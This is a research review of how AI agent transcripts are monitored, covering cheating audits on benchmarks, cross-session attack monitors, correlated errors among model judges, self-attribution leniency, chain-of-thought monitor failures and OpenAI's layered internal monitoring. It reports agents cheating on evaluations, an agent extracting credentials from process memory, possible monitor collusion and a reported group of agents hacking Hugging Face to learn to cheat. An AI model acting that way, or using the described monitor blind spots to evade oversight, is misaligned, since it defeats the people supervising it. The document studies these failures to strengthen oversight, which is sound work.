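On TRACE, a second set of cheating transcripts, average precision fell for every method as collections grew. For Meerkat with Qwen3.5, it fell from 0.76 in collections of 10 to 0.48 in collections of 100. Meerkat's AUROC fell only from 0.88 to 0.81, so most of the decline in precision probably came from the lower base rate. The monitor that read one transcript at a time did about as well as Meerkat, so Meerkat's extra search is hard to justify for this kind of fault.

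### More reasoning

A model can generate more reasoning before it answers, which costs more. Stein and colleagues ran Meerkat with GPT-5.4 on a cyberattack collection of the larger size, ten times at each of four levels of reasoning effort. They counted a run as successful if its AUROC exceeded 0.5. The success rate was 10% at the lowest level and 50% at the highest, which used 13 times as much reasoning.

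With ten runs per level, that is one success against five, and a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in seven. Most runs had an AUROC of either about 0.39 or above 0.65. This suggests that the agent either found a useful lead or followed a wrong one, and that more reasoning made it more likely to find a useful one.

Repeating the search might be a better use of the same budget. If low-effort runs are independent and each succeeds 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of 13 succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹³, or about 75%. Somebody would then have to work out which run had succeeded, and each might report a different set of suspicious transcripts. But checking six transcripts is much quicker than searching 600, so repeating the search could be worthwhile if the review budget allows it.

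### Audits of real agents

Stein and colleagues also used Meerkat to look for cheating in public transcripts from tests of AI agents. Terminal-Bench 2.0 ranks systems by how many computing tasks they complete, and the leading entry had completed 81.8%. Meerkat found that on two tasks, the software around the model had given it a file containing the correct answers. The researchers then replaced the results of every run that referred to such files with those of another system using the same model. The score fell to 71.7%, which would have put the entry in 14th place. This probably removed some honest successes too, because many of the files seemed to contain ordinary guidance.

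Related runs made part of this pattern easier to recognise. One task required the agent to work out a network of relationships from data, and in all five successful runs the agent wrote down the right network without analysing the data. One such run might look like a lucky guess or a gap in the record, but five make it much more likely that the answer came from a common source.

Meerkat's accuracy depended heavily on the model it used. With Claude Opus 4.6, it found both cases of supplied answers and raised one false alarm. With GPT-5.4, it found one case and raised three false alarms, and with GPT-5.4-mini, it found neither and raised four.

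In CyBench, a set of cybersecurity exercises, Meerkat found that agents had cheated in 16 of 464 successful runs, often by looking up published solutions. That is about four times as many cases as earlier audits had found, though those audits covered fewer runs. These results show that Meerkat can find real cheating, but not what share of cases it catches, because nobody knows how many it missed.

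### Faults that recur across runs

Meerkat needs a rule to check, but developers often have a vaguer question, such as why their agent keeps failing. A guide from OpenAI gives the example of a specialist agent that repeatedly misses the same signal, a pattern a developer can recognise only by looking at many runs together. The guide demonstrates its method on invented data, so it doesn't measure accuracy.

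*Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for this kind of question. Some of its agents read a sample of transcripts and suggest patterns. Others each test one suggestion on every transcript, using code that returns only summaries and totals so that the full transcripts never fill up one model's input.

In a test on expert-level academic questions, the system examined wrong answers for which the agent had written Python code. In 94 of 112 such runs, the code ran without an error but used the wrong mathematical model. The agent cross-checked its work in 19 runs and never found the mistake, because it only checked whether its results were consistent with the same wrong model. Comparing the runs shows that the agent needs a different way of checking, whereas a developer who read only one of these transcripts might have fixed a single formula.

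Experts who used the system's reports to improve an agent raised its success rate by 30.4 percentage points, compared with 16.2 points for the best alternative. This result measures how useful the reports were for debugging, but Manglik and colleagues did not test whether the system could find rare or deliberate harm. That is doubtful because the system starts with a random sample of transcripts. If only 6 of 600 transcripts are harmful, a random sample of 30 has about a 74% chance of containing none.

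### Linking requests across accounts as they arrive

An audit of stored transcripts finds harm after it has happened. In 2025, Anthropic uncovered an espionage campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) introduces a monitor that tries to combine such evidence while a campaign is still under way.

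A standard monitor first gives each new request a suspicion score. The system compares the request's embedding with the centre of each cluster, and either adds the request to the nearest cluster or starts a new one. Each cluster keeps a record of its most suspicious requests. If the new request looks suspicious enough, or its cluster has collected enough evidence from different sessions, a language model reads the request together with the most suspicious earlier ones and decides whether to allow it.

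The method is fast enough for live use because it compares requests with cluster centres, and there are far fewer clusters than conversations. The language model reads only a small share of requests, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

Brown and colleagues mixed 50 simulated cyberattack campaigns into ordinary agent traffic, with 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless conversations in which the monitor refused something. The last column applies these rates to traffic with 272 harmful conversations.

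| Background and monitor | Campaigns caught | False-alarm rate | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times, linked across accounts | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% | 64–84 of 2,720 |
| 10 times, one context at a time | 75% | 2.7% | 74 of 2,720 |
| 100 times, linked across accounts | 65.8% | 1.5% | 400 of 27,200 |
| 100 times, one context at a time | 55% | 1.5% | 400 of 27,200 |

Linking requests caught more campaigns at both levels of background traffic. The drop in hit rate between the two levels is harder to interpret because the false-alarm rates also differ. The monitor that reads one context doesn't read the other conversations, so adding more of them can't make it worse at judging any one. Its hit rate fell from 75% to 55% mainly because it used a stricter threshold, which probably also explains much of the linked monitor's decline.

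Comparing false-alarm rates at a similar hit rate is fairer. With 10 times background, the linked monitor caught 81% to 87% of campaigns at false-alarm rates of 2.4% to 3.1%. With 100 times background, it caught 85% at a rate of 4.3%, while the monitor that reads one context caught as many only at a rate of 9.0%. Brown and colleagues conclude that linking still helps in heavy traffic, but that its advantage is smaller.

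Regular users would meet refusals more often than a false-alarm rate of 1.5% suggests. If refusals were independent, someone who had ten harmless conversations would have about a 14% chance of at least one refusal. Repeated chances also raise the share of campaigns caught, because a campaign counts as caught if the monitor refuses something in any of its conversations. Even with only an 11% chance of doing so in each conversation, the monitor would catch 69% of ten-conversation campaigns.

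The linked monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier than the standard one, and often before they reached their most harmful stages.

### Related activity and the monitor's memory

Six people then spent two months trying to get past the monitor, in nearly 3,000 sessions. The monitor flagged a larger share of harmful requests as related activity built up in other sessions. As activity built up within a single conversation, the share rose only for the first few thousand tokens.

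This is partly by design, because the monitor is instructed to treat suspicious behaviour repeated across several sessions as stronger evidence than repetition within one. The result also covers only harmful requests. To show that related activity makes the monitor better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and not just more suspicious, Brown and colleagues would have to report how often it flagged harmless requests as similar activity accumulated.

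The system also caught attackers who weren't spreading a task over several accounts. They tended to reuse variations of the same attack, so evidence from each attempt helped the monitor recognise the next. Xu describes a similar result from AI control, the study of safeguards that should work even against a deliberately harmful AI. A monitor that tracked suspicious signs across related work did much better than monitors that only saw more history.

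The monitor's memory of earlier requests also caused false alarms. In early versions, ambiguous examples stayed in a cluster's memory for too long. A harmless request on the same topic then appeared next to several suspicious ones, and the monitor was more likely to refuse it. People who defend computer systems are especially at risk of being refused this way, because their questions can closely resemble an attacker's. In the final version, Brown and colleagues removed duplicates from each cluster's record and showed the language model only the most suspicious entries. These changes keep many weak examples from adding up to a strong case, but a single misleading example with a high score can still affect every similar request that follows.

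## Monitors that make the same mistakes as each other and as the agents

People soon notice when a monitor refuses harmless requests, because the refusals block their work, but they are much less likely to notice when it approves harmful actions. If a monitor approves every instance of one kind of harm, watching more agents only gives it more chances to repeat the mistake.

Suppose ten copies of one model develop the same fault, and a monitor has a 20% chance of missing it in each transcript. The monitor misses two of the ten on average, whether or not its misses are related. But the chance of missing all ten is about one in ten million if the misses are independent, and 20% if a blind spot makes the monitor miss either all ten or none.

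Most real monitors probably fall in between. The middle row of this table assumes that the miss rate follows a beta distribution across kinds of fault.

| Correlation between misses | Average misses | Chance of catching all ten | Chance of missing all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 11% | 0.00001% |
| 0.3 | 2 | 40% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 2 | 80% | 20% |

If reviewers fix only the transcripts that the monitor flags, the average harm is the same in all three rows. But if they check every copy after a single flag, lasting harm occurs only when the monitor flags none of the copies, which is about two million times as likely in the last row as in the first.

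An ordinary accuracy test gives a miss rate of 20% in every row. A test set of 1,000 transcripts with 1,000 different faults can't distinguish the rows, because no fault appears twice. The tester has to include several instances of each fault and report the results for each kind separately.

*Lightweight Restraints for Powerful Agents* (2026) gives a real example. Its monitor, Gleipnir 27B, flagged 28% of 124 transcripts in which an agent had cheated on a programming problem. But 69 of the 124 came from a single problem, and Gleipnir flagged at most 3% of those, so it caught at least 60% of the rest. Only one of the other monitors tested flagged more than 3% of the 69.

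### Two judges and one false claim

Adding a second monitor helps only when it catches what the first one misses. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) analyse the simplest case, in which two judges decide separately whether the same claim is true.

Consider only false claims. Let E₁ be 1 when the first judge wrongly accepts a claim and 0 when it rejects it, and define E₂ in the same way for the second judge. The averages of E₁ and E₂ are the judges' error rates, p₁ and p₂. The product E₁E₂ is 1 only when both judges accept the claim, so its average is the rate of shared errors. The covariance of E₁ and E₂ is that average minus p₁p₂. It also equals the correlation ρ times the two standard deviations, and a variable that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)). Therefore

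rate of shared errors = p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1−p₁)·p₂(1−p₂)).

Suppose one judge accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.5% of false claims. At ρ = 0.3, the second term adds 0.3 × √(0.09 × 0.0475), or about 2 percentage points, raising the shared error rate to about 2.5%. The highest possible rate is 5%, when the weaker judge makes every error the better one makes. Disagreement between the judges exposes 90% of the better judge's errors at ρ = 0 but only about half of them at ρ = 0.3.

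A lower correlation doesn't always mean fewer shared errors. If the operator replaces the better judge with one that lowers ρ to 0.2 but has an error rate of 10%, the rate of shared errors rises to 2.8%.

### How much language models' errors overlap

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models, most of them on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On the leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. On the leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had more options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

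On the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer raised this agreement by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by about 8. On the smaller one, a shared developer added only 2 points and accuracy mattered much more. Kim and colleagues' regression implies that when two models of average accuracy are both wrong there, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. For two models each one standard deviation more accurate, the figure is about 74%.

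Random choice is a fairly weak baseline, though, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even models with nothing in common would agree more often than chance. Mistakes in the answer key could also explain part of the trend with accuracy, because when the key is wrong, two good models will both give the right answer and both be marked wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in its group. Models' mistakes overlapped more in the more accurate groups.

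Goel and colleagues also had nine models mark the answers of 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from its smaller relative, Qwen2.5-7B, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, however, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. Shared misconceptions would be enough to make a judge favour its relatives, even if it didn't do so deliberately.

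### Nine judges worth about two votes

Overlapping errors also reduce the value of a panel. Suppose the errors of n judges each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their average is σ²(1 + (n−1)ρ)/n, whereas m independent judges would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of votes*:

m = n/(1 + (n−1)ρ).

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer for each pair was the most common choice among 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. Even an unlimited number of models with that correlation would be equivalent to only 1/0.39, or about 2.6,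 independent votes.

The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. Kohli calculates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.02%. An operator who treated these unanimous verdicts as almost certain would therefore be overconfident.

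Some of these pairs are ambiguous, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. However, the effective number of votes rose only to 2.7 on pairs where at least 80% of people had agreed. Kohli estimates that ten human labels for the main set of pairs are equivalent to 5.8 independent votes, which suggests that language models' errors overlap more than people's do. That estimate is based on labels drawn at random from the pooled answers, so it ignores any habits of individual people.

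The formula also applies to one monitor that reads transcripts from ten copies of an agent. If its misses have a correlation of 0.3, the ten readings are equivalent to about 2.7 independent ones. An operator who expects at least one of many copies to reveal a fault should therefore assume far fewer independent chances of catching it than there are copies.

A panel can be very accurate even when its judges mostly repeat each other and so count as only a few effective votes. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) combined seven models with three prompts each to check product labels in an online shop. The 21 set-ups were worth about 2.6 effective votes, but when an expert reviewed 100 of their unanimous verdicts that matched the original label, none were wrong. A sample of 100 can't rule out an error rate of 3%, but the result is much better than Kohli's. It is usually clear whether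 a product description supports a stated colour or size.

None of these experiments varied the number of agents that a judge watched, so they tested the effect of relatedness but not of load. They do show that adding monitors and relying on their agreement has limited value as a response to a growing load. In Kohli's panel, the sixth to ninth judges together added only about a fifth of a vote.

### Judges from different families

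A common recommendation is to choose judges from different *families*, groups of related models that usually come from one developer. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open models from five families. They trained simple classifiers called *probes* to read a true-or-false verdict from each model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing text. With one type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% of false claims to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

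The formula for two judges explains why so little changed. With the first type of probe, shared errors averaged 9.1% across all pairs, of which 5.4 percentage points came from the error rates alone and 3.7 from correlation. Mixing families reduces only the part due to correlation. Shared errors ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so an operator could gain far more by measuring a few specific pairs than by picking two judges from different families.

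The comparison was biased against mixed pairs because two of the five families each contained only one model. Those two models could appear only in mixed pairs, and they were less accurate than average. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, mixing families still made no difference with one type of probe and reduced shared errors by about one point with the other.

Kohli's results give even less reason to expect that mixing developers will help. In each of the three pairs of judges with the most similar errors, the two judges came from different developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most similar pair. A panel with only the best judge from each family was worth 1.9 independent votes, slightly less than the full panel of nine.

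Other studies found more benefit from mixing model families. In Scarinci and colleagues' test, three families with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time, while one model voting three times, with three prompts, was right 89.9% of the time. The comparison is useful because both panels had the same number of votes, but one model voting three times is a weaker baseline than Gorbett and colleagues' pairs of different models from one family.

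In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) studied 17 models that answer questions about pictures. Their results correlated at 0.67 within model families and 0.53 across them, so the whole group was worth only about three independent voters. Five of the models belonged to one family, which could therefore outvote better models. Giving each family a single vote raised accuracy by 26 percentage points on questions where the best model had been right but the original vote had been wrong.

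That gain overstates the new method's benefit. It came from only 2.5% of the questions, and Bugaud had selected those because the original vote got them wrong. On the much larger set of questions that both the best model and the majority had answered correctly, the new method lost 1.5 points, so the two effects roughly cancelled overall. More refined methods, which also accounted for each family's accuracy, beat the original vote by 0.2 to 2.5 points.

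### Checking a relative's answers

The strongest evidence for mixing model families comes from *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025). Lu and colleagues had one model solve a problem and another check the answer, rather than having both judge the same outside claims. They tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, including mathematics, Sudoku and general knowledge.

Their measure of success is the share of accepted answers that are correct, minus the share of all answers that are correct. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 answers right and the checker accepts 95% of those, or 57. If the checker also accepts half of the 40 wrong answers, 57 of the 77 accepted answers are correct, or 74%, a gain of 14 points. If it accepts only a fifth of the wrong answers, 57 of the 65 accepted answers are correct, or 88%, a gain of 28 points.

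Checking helped most when the checker came from a different model family and least when a model checked its own answers. Models that solved problems better were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

Problem difficulty could explain some of this pattern, even if related models were no more likely to make the same mistakes than unrelated ones. A strong model makes most of its mistakes on hard problems, where it is also a poor checker. Weaker models from other families make many mistakes on easy problems, which a strong checker will catch. Separating the two explanations would require giving the same wrong answers to related and unrelated checkers of equal ability. Lu and colleagues found that gains from checking shrank as the solver's and checker's answers became more alike, which supports the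 role of resemblance but doesn't rule out difficulty as a partial explanation.

The judges in Gorbett and colleagues' study read claims that neither judge had written, and the researchers note that errors may be more closely related when one model judges another's output. Model family therefore probably matters more when an operator chooses a monitor for a particular agent than when the operator assembles a panel to assess outside claims.

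### Leniency towards a model's own actions

The errors that Lu and colleagues measured are mostly failures of knowledge, in which a checker accepts a wrong answer because it doesn't detect the mistake. With misconduct, a monitor might be able to recognise a leak of confidential documents and still not report it because the agent is the same model.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested this directly with ten models. In the main experiment on code, a model wrote a patch for a software problem and then rated how likely the patch was to be correct. It gave the rating either in the same conversation or in a new one, where the patch was presented as if a user had supplied it. The researchers then ran the software's own tests to see which patches worked.

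| How GPT-5 rated its own patches | AUROC |
|---|---|
| In a new conversation | 0.99 |
| In its next reply after writing the patch | 0.92 |
| In the same reply as the patch | 0.89 |

The model ranked a broken patch above a working one in 11% of pairs when it gave the rating in the same reply, compared with 1% in a new conversation. The ratings rose mainly for broken patches, where leniency does the most harm. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.99 when it rated the same patches in the same formats, as if it had written them, so the conversation format alone can't explain the drop.

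The effect was larger in some tests of harmful actions. In one, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch in which it had followed a malicious instruction hidden in the code. Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave a leak of confidential documents a risk score of 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation and 0 after leaking the documents itself. Letting models reason more didn't reliably help.

Simply telling a model that it had written the patch usually changed its rating by less than half a point out of 10. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a similar test in which models rated transcripts that Anthropic attributed to Claude. The bias was below 0.2 points out of 10 for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, but larger for the smaller Haiku 4.5. These results are mildly reassuring, but the test measured the effect of stated authorship, which Khullar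 and colleagues found to be the weaker cause of bias.

These results suggest that copying the transcript into a new conversation before asking for a judgement is an easy precaution. A developer who tests a monitor on a fixed set of transcripts from other models won't see the leniency, and may then choose a threshold at which the monitor misses too much when it reads its own work. The results come from short, simple tasks, so the size of the effect in long agent runs is unknown.

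Studies of models as graders give mixed results. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models graded medical conversations of four lengths, and in all 32 combinations of model and length, the model ranked its own conversations higher than outside judges did. But Claude Opus scored its own work lower than outside judges did. A model can rank its own work higher while scoring it lower if it is even stricter with other models' work. The score matters more than the ranking for a monitor with a fixed threshold, so Opus might flag its own faults more often than an outside monitor would.

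In *aipsy-judge* (2026), a Gemini judge gave its own replies an average of 4.14 for psychological safety, while two judges from other developers gave the same replies 3.16. The Gemini judge also flagged 9.7% of replies to people in crisis as failures, while Claude flagged 30.8%. Those replies included some from other models, so much of the second gap may reflect general leniency rather than favoritism toward its own replies.

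By contrast, *MHSafeEval* (2026) found no sign that OpenAI and Google models favoured their own family when judging mental-health advice. The two judges agreed about as often on advice from an OpenAI model as on advice from a Google one. But agreement is a weak test because it doesn't show which judge is being lenient. *ADVERSA* (2026) compared judges' scores for their own and other models' safety responses, but its 15 conversations were too few to establish whether judges favour their own.

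### What a related monitor may understand better

Relatedness may also help a monitor, though there is less evidence for this. GPT-5 had an AUROC of 0.99 on its own patches in a new conversation, so using the same model needn't be a handicap, at least for this kind of fault. But that score is too close to perfect to show whether using the same model is an advantage.

A related model may be particularly useful for interpreting an agent's activations, which are numbers that mean nothing to a human reader. Anthropic trained an earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview to turn them into short, plain-language descriptions. In one case, the agent lacked the credentials to finish a task and began searching a running program's memory for them. The descriptions of its activations included "attempting to extract secrets from an active Python process's memory".

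An earlier version of the same model seems a natural choice for this job because its internal workings should be similar. This reasoning is plausible, but the example doesn't test it by comparing the earlier version with an unrelated model trained to do the same thing. Anthropic also warns that the descriptions may contain invented details, and puts more trust in ideas that recur in many of them.

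Access to activations doesn't remove shared errors. In Gorbett and colleagues' experiment, reading the models' activations with probes, rather than using their answers, cut shared errors from 13.3% of false claims to 9.1%, but only because the probes were more accurate. The probes' errors were at least as closely correlated as those in the answers.

More capable related models might also collude, with the monitor recognising a copy of itself and deliberately staying silent. Khullar and colleagues think this is very unlikely in the models they tested. They argue that ordinary leniency can have the same result, so ruling out collusion does not show that the monitor will report problems.

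### Misses that come from missing evidence

Monitors that have little in common can still miss the same things, because they all read the same inadequate transcript. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Stickland (2026) gave seven models everyday choices, such as which flight to book, and added an irrelevant remark, such as a criticism of one airline's labour practices. The remark reversed the model's choice 43% of the time. Monitors were told which remark to look for, then read the model's written reasoning and judged whether the remark had influenced the model.

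Duzan and Stickland used five monitor set-ups, with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each caught between 4% and 23% of the cases. Only 27% of the cases were caught by at least one monitor, compared with the 53% expected if their misses had been independent.

The monitors did much better when the prompt told the models to act on the remark and hide the reason, because the models often mentioned this instruction in their reasoning. Individual set-ups then caught 51% to 83%, and all five together caught 88%. In another test, detection rose from 12% to 51% when the model could connect the remark to its choice only by working through several linked facts, presumably because more of the influence had to appear in writing. For the remaining cases, a second run of the model without the remark would be more useful than a sixth monitor.

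*JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) tested three small models from different developers as judges of short factual claims, with and without a trusted reference text for each claim. Some of the claims contained a wrong number or name. Without the text, the correlation between the models' misses was 0.40 for wrong numbers and 0.37 for wrong names. All three accepted the same false claim more often than they would have if their misses were independent, by a factor of 3 for numbers and 18 for names. With the text, the three models never all accepted a false claim.

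Trusted references are a best case. With automatically retrieved texts, the panel still accepted fewer false claims than it did without references, but it also rejected more true ones. An operator who can afford either a second monitor or better records of what the agent did, but not both, should still probably try the records first, because the references removed the shared misses in these experiments more completely than any choice of monitors did.

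Operators can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues paired each claim with its opposite, for example that 61 is below 72 and that 61 is above 72. If two judges each accept both statements, they share at least one error. On three sets of claims, 8% to 37% of the statements that two models both accepted were false. Contradictions alone proved that at least 2% to 11% were false. The check misses errors where both judges accept the false statement and reject the true one, and a judge trained to be consistent will make mostly errors of that kind.

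## An AI laboratory monitoring its own agents

AI companies increasingly use agents for their own work, including training new models and researching safety. An agent with access to this work could, for instance, sabotage research into the risks it poses. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore have monitors read their agents' transcripts and flag suspicious ones for people to check. This monitoring is *offline*, meaning the monitor reads about an action after the agent has taken it.

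A company that monitors its own agents can read the activations of the model that runs them, which outsiders can rarely do. It also has good reasons to choose monitors closely related to the agents. It already owns suitable models, and using a competitor's would require sharing confidential research.

### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated monitoring layers followed by a human response. Layer 0 is a set of probes that read the agent's activations. Layer 1 is a language model that reviews the agent's work, layer 2 is an agent that investigates, and layer 3 is a further automated investigation. OpenAI wants people to learn of misbehaviour early enough to stop it from escalating.

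The order probably reflects how much computation each method takes. A probe takes little because it uses numbers that the agent's model has already computed. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) presents probes as an efficient way to detect *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a good score without doing the task as intended. A reviewing model has to process the transcript itself, and an investigating agent may take many steps on a single case.

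In August 2026, OpenAI said its new safety monitoring required about 20% extra computation, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). If the computation for each word is proportional to a model's size, that would be enough for a monitor a fifth as large as the agent's model to read every transcript once, or for an equally large monitor to read a fifth of them, with nothing left for investigations. This estimate is rough because processing existing text usually takes less computation than generating it, but it suggests why a company might reserve its strongest monitor for a small share of runs.

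Automated layers can stay as accurate when the fleet grows if every transcript gets its own call to the monitor. Ten times as many agents then need ten times as much monitoring computation. Human reviewers are harder to add than computation, so a growing fleet is likely to overload them first.

The laboratory also has to act quickly when an agent is flagged. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take three more actions in that time. If the flag first waited an hour for a reviewer, the agent would take another 360, so a faster review would help much more than a faster shutdown.

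### How many runs reach people

The human workload depends on how many runs reach people and how long each takes to judge. As an invented example, suppose agents complete a million runs a day, 100 of them harmful, and each run goes through up to three automated checks. Each check forwards 90% of the harmful runs it receives. The probe and the reviewing model each forward 5% of the harmless runs they receive, and the investigating agent forwards 10%.

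| Check | Harmless runs passed on | Harmful runs passed on | Harmful runs discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 50,000 | 90 | 10 |
| Reviewing model | 2,500 | 81 | 9 |
| Investigating agent | 250 | 73 | 8 |

People receive 323 runs a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them takes 54 hours, which requires about seven full-time reviewers. Without the investigating agent, people would receive 2,581 runs a day, and the company would need 54 reviewers. The agent therefore reduces the number of reviewers needed by 47, but it also keeps eight harmful runs a day from reaching a person.

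If the reviewers recognise 90% of the harmful runs they receive, the whole system catches 66 of the 100, even though each part has a hit rate of 90%. If monitoring reaches only 80% of runs and the rest are just as likely to be harmful, the total falls to 52. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes an outside test that found gaps in coverage. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error) and every evaluation of models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra.

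The example assumes that the checks make unrelated errors. If all three missed the same ten harmful runs, 90 would reach people instead of 73. Overlapping misses increase the number caught because every check must flag a run before it reaches a person. In a panel where any one judge can raise the alarm, they would reduce it. But if the checks' false alarms overlapped just as closely, about 50,000 harmless runs would reach people instead of 250. The later checks exist mainly to remove false alarms, so they need to use different evidence from the probe or reason differently.

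### Finding out what the monitors miss

OpenAI tests its system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has testers try to defeat the monitoring.

How much a random audit reveals depends on which check discarded the runs. In the example, the probe discards about 950,000 runs, ten of them harmful. An auditor who reads 1,000 of these at random has only a 1% chance of finding a harmful run. The chance rises to 17% if the auditor instead reads 1,000 runs that the reviewing model discarded, and to 99% for runs that the investigating agent discarded. A company could therefore learn a lot from audits about its later checks but almost nothing about its probes, which it would have to test with simulated attacks.

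OpenAI has reported that a monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. This result could overstate the monitor's accuracy, because employees may notice only obvious faults. Suppose half of all faults are obvious and the monitor catches all of those, but it catches only 20% of the rest, which employees never notice. It would still flag every transcript that employees flagged, but it would catch only 60% of all faults.

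Simulated attacks can include subtler faults, but only those that somebody has thought of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in new ways that existing tests had not caught before deployment. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. A monitor's score on past incidents may therefore be a poor guide to its hit rate on a model that can work for much longer.

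### Misses and false alarms across 22 models

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 language models as monitors, 12 proprietary and 10 open. The models judged 3,010 samples of question answering, code and reasoning. Half contained misbehaviour, and each of these had a harmless counterpart written for the same task, so a monitor that flagged every risky topic would have flagged the harmless sample too.

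The monitors' miss rates ranged from under 10% to about 70%. Monitors that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 between the two rates. For example, GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash missed relatively little but raised moderately more false alarms, while the very small Qwen3-0.6B missed more and raised fewer false alarms.

The correlation of −0.54 between miss and false-alarm rates means that a linear relationship accounts for only 29% of the variation in miss rates, which leaves plenty of room for some monitors to be better than others. GLM-4.7 and Grok-4-Fast had a comparatively good balance of the two rates, while many other models had both more misses and more false alarms than some competitor. Replacing one of those models with a better competitor could reduce misses without adding false alarms, which changing a threshold cannot do.

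The trade-off also depended on the kind of misbehaviour. Monitors most easily detected violations of safety rules and permissions, such as insecure code. When instructed to quote evidence for each flag, they missed fewer of these violations but raised far more false alarms. Yang and colleagues suggest that the monitors read too much into text that was easy to quote.

Monitors missed many cases in which a hint in the question had led a model to the wrong answer, though they raised few false alarms. Asking for evidence barely helped, possibly because the hint's influence was spread through the reasoning. Many different monitoring models struggled, so they may share a weakness in detecting this kind of fault, although average miss rates don't show whether they missed the same samples. Results were more mixed for *specification gaming*, in which a model exploits a loophole in how its work is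 judged.

Yang and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to be a better monitor. After training on insecure code, its miss rate for that fault fell from 59% to zero, with a false-alarm rate of 3%, but it missed 86% of specification gaming in code. When they trained it on their full collection of 153,581 examples, it missed 70% of specification gaming, up from 49% before any training. When they trained it on questions with misleading hints, it had few misses in almost every category, but its false-alarm rates were 64% to 93%.

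Both outcomes would be a problem in a first check. A check trained on familiar faults may discard unfamiliar ones that a stronger model would have detected later. A check that flags most harmless work sends nearly everything on to the next layer. OpenAI's probes read activations instead of text, so they may behave differently, but the question of how well training on known faults carries over to new ones applies to them too.

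The benchmark's error rates are a poor guide to how often OpenAI's current monitors err. Yang and colleagues mostly chose models that cost less than $10 per million output tokens, and stronger models have since come out. Most samples were also far shorter than the record of an agent that has worked for a day. Each monitor judged one sample at a time, so the experiment didn't test how accuracy changes when a monitor watches more agents or more closely related ones.

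### Agents that act together

According to Goodfire, hundreds of related OpenAI agents worked together in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They were trying to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation.

An incident of this kind gives a monitor hundreds of chances to detect it, but it can also overwhelm the people who review the flags. If 300 agents each triggered one flag, the seven reviewers in the example would need a combined 50 hours to judge them separately, nearly a full day's work for each reviewer. They could instead group the flags and judge them as one case, as security analysts do with related alerts.

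An investigating agent seems well suited to this grouping because it could open other agents' transcripts and look for a common plan, but it can investigate only what the earlier layers send it. If each run looks harmless on its own, those layers will send nothing unless they combine weak evidence across runs, as Brown and colleagues' monitor for live traffic does.

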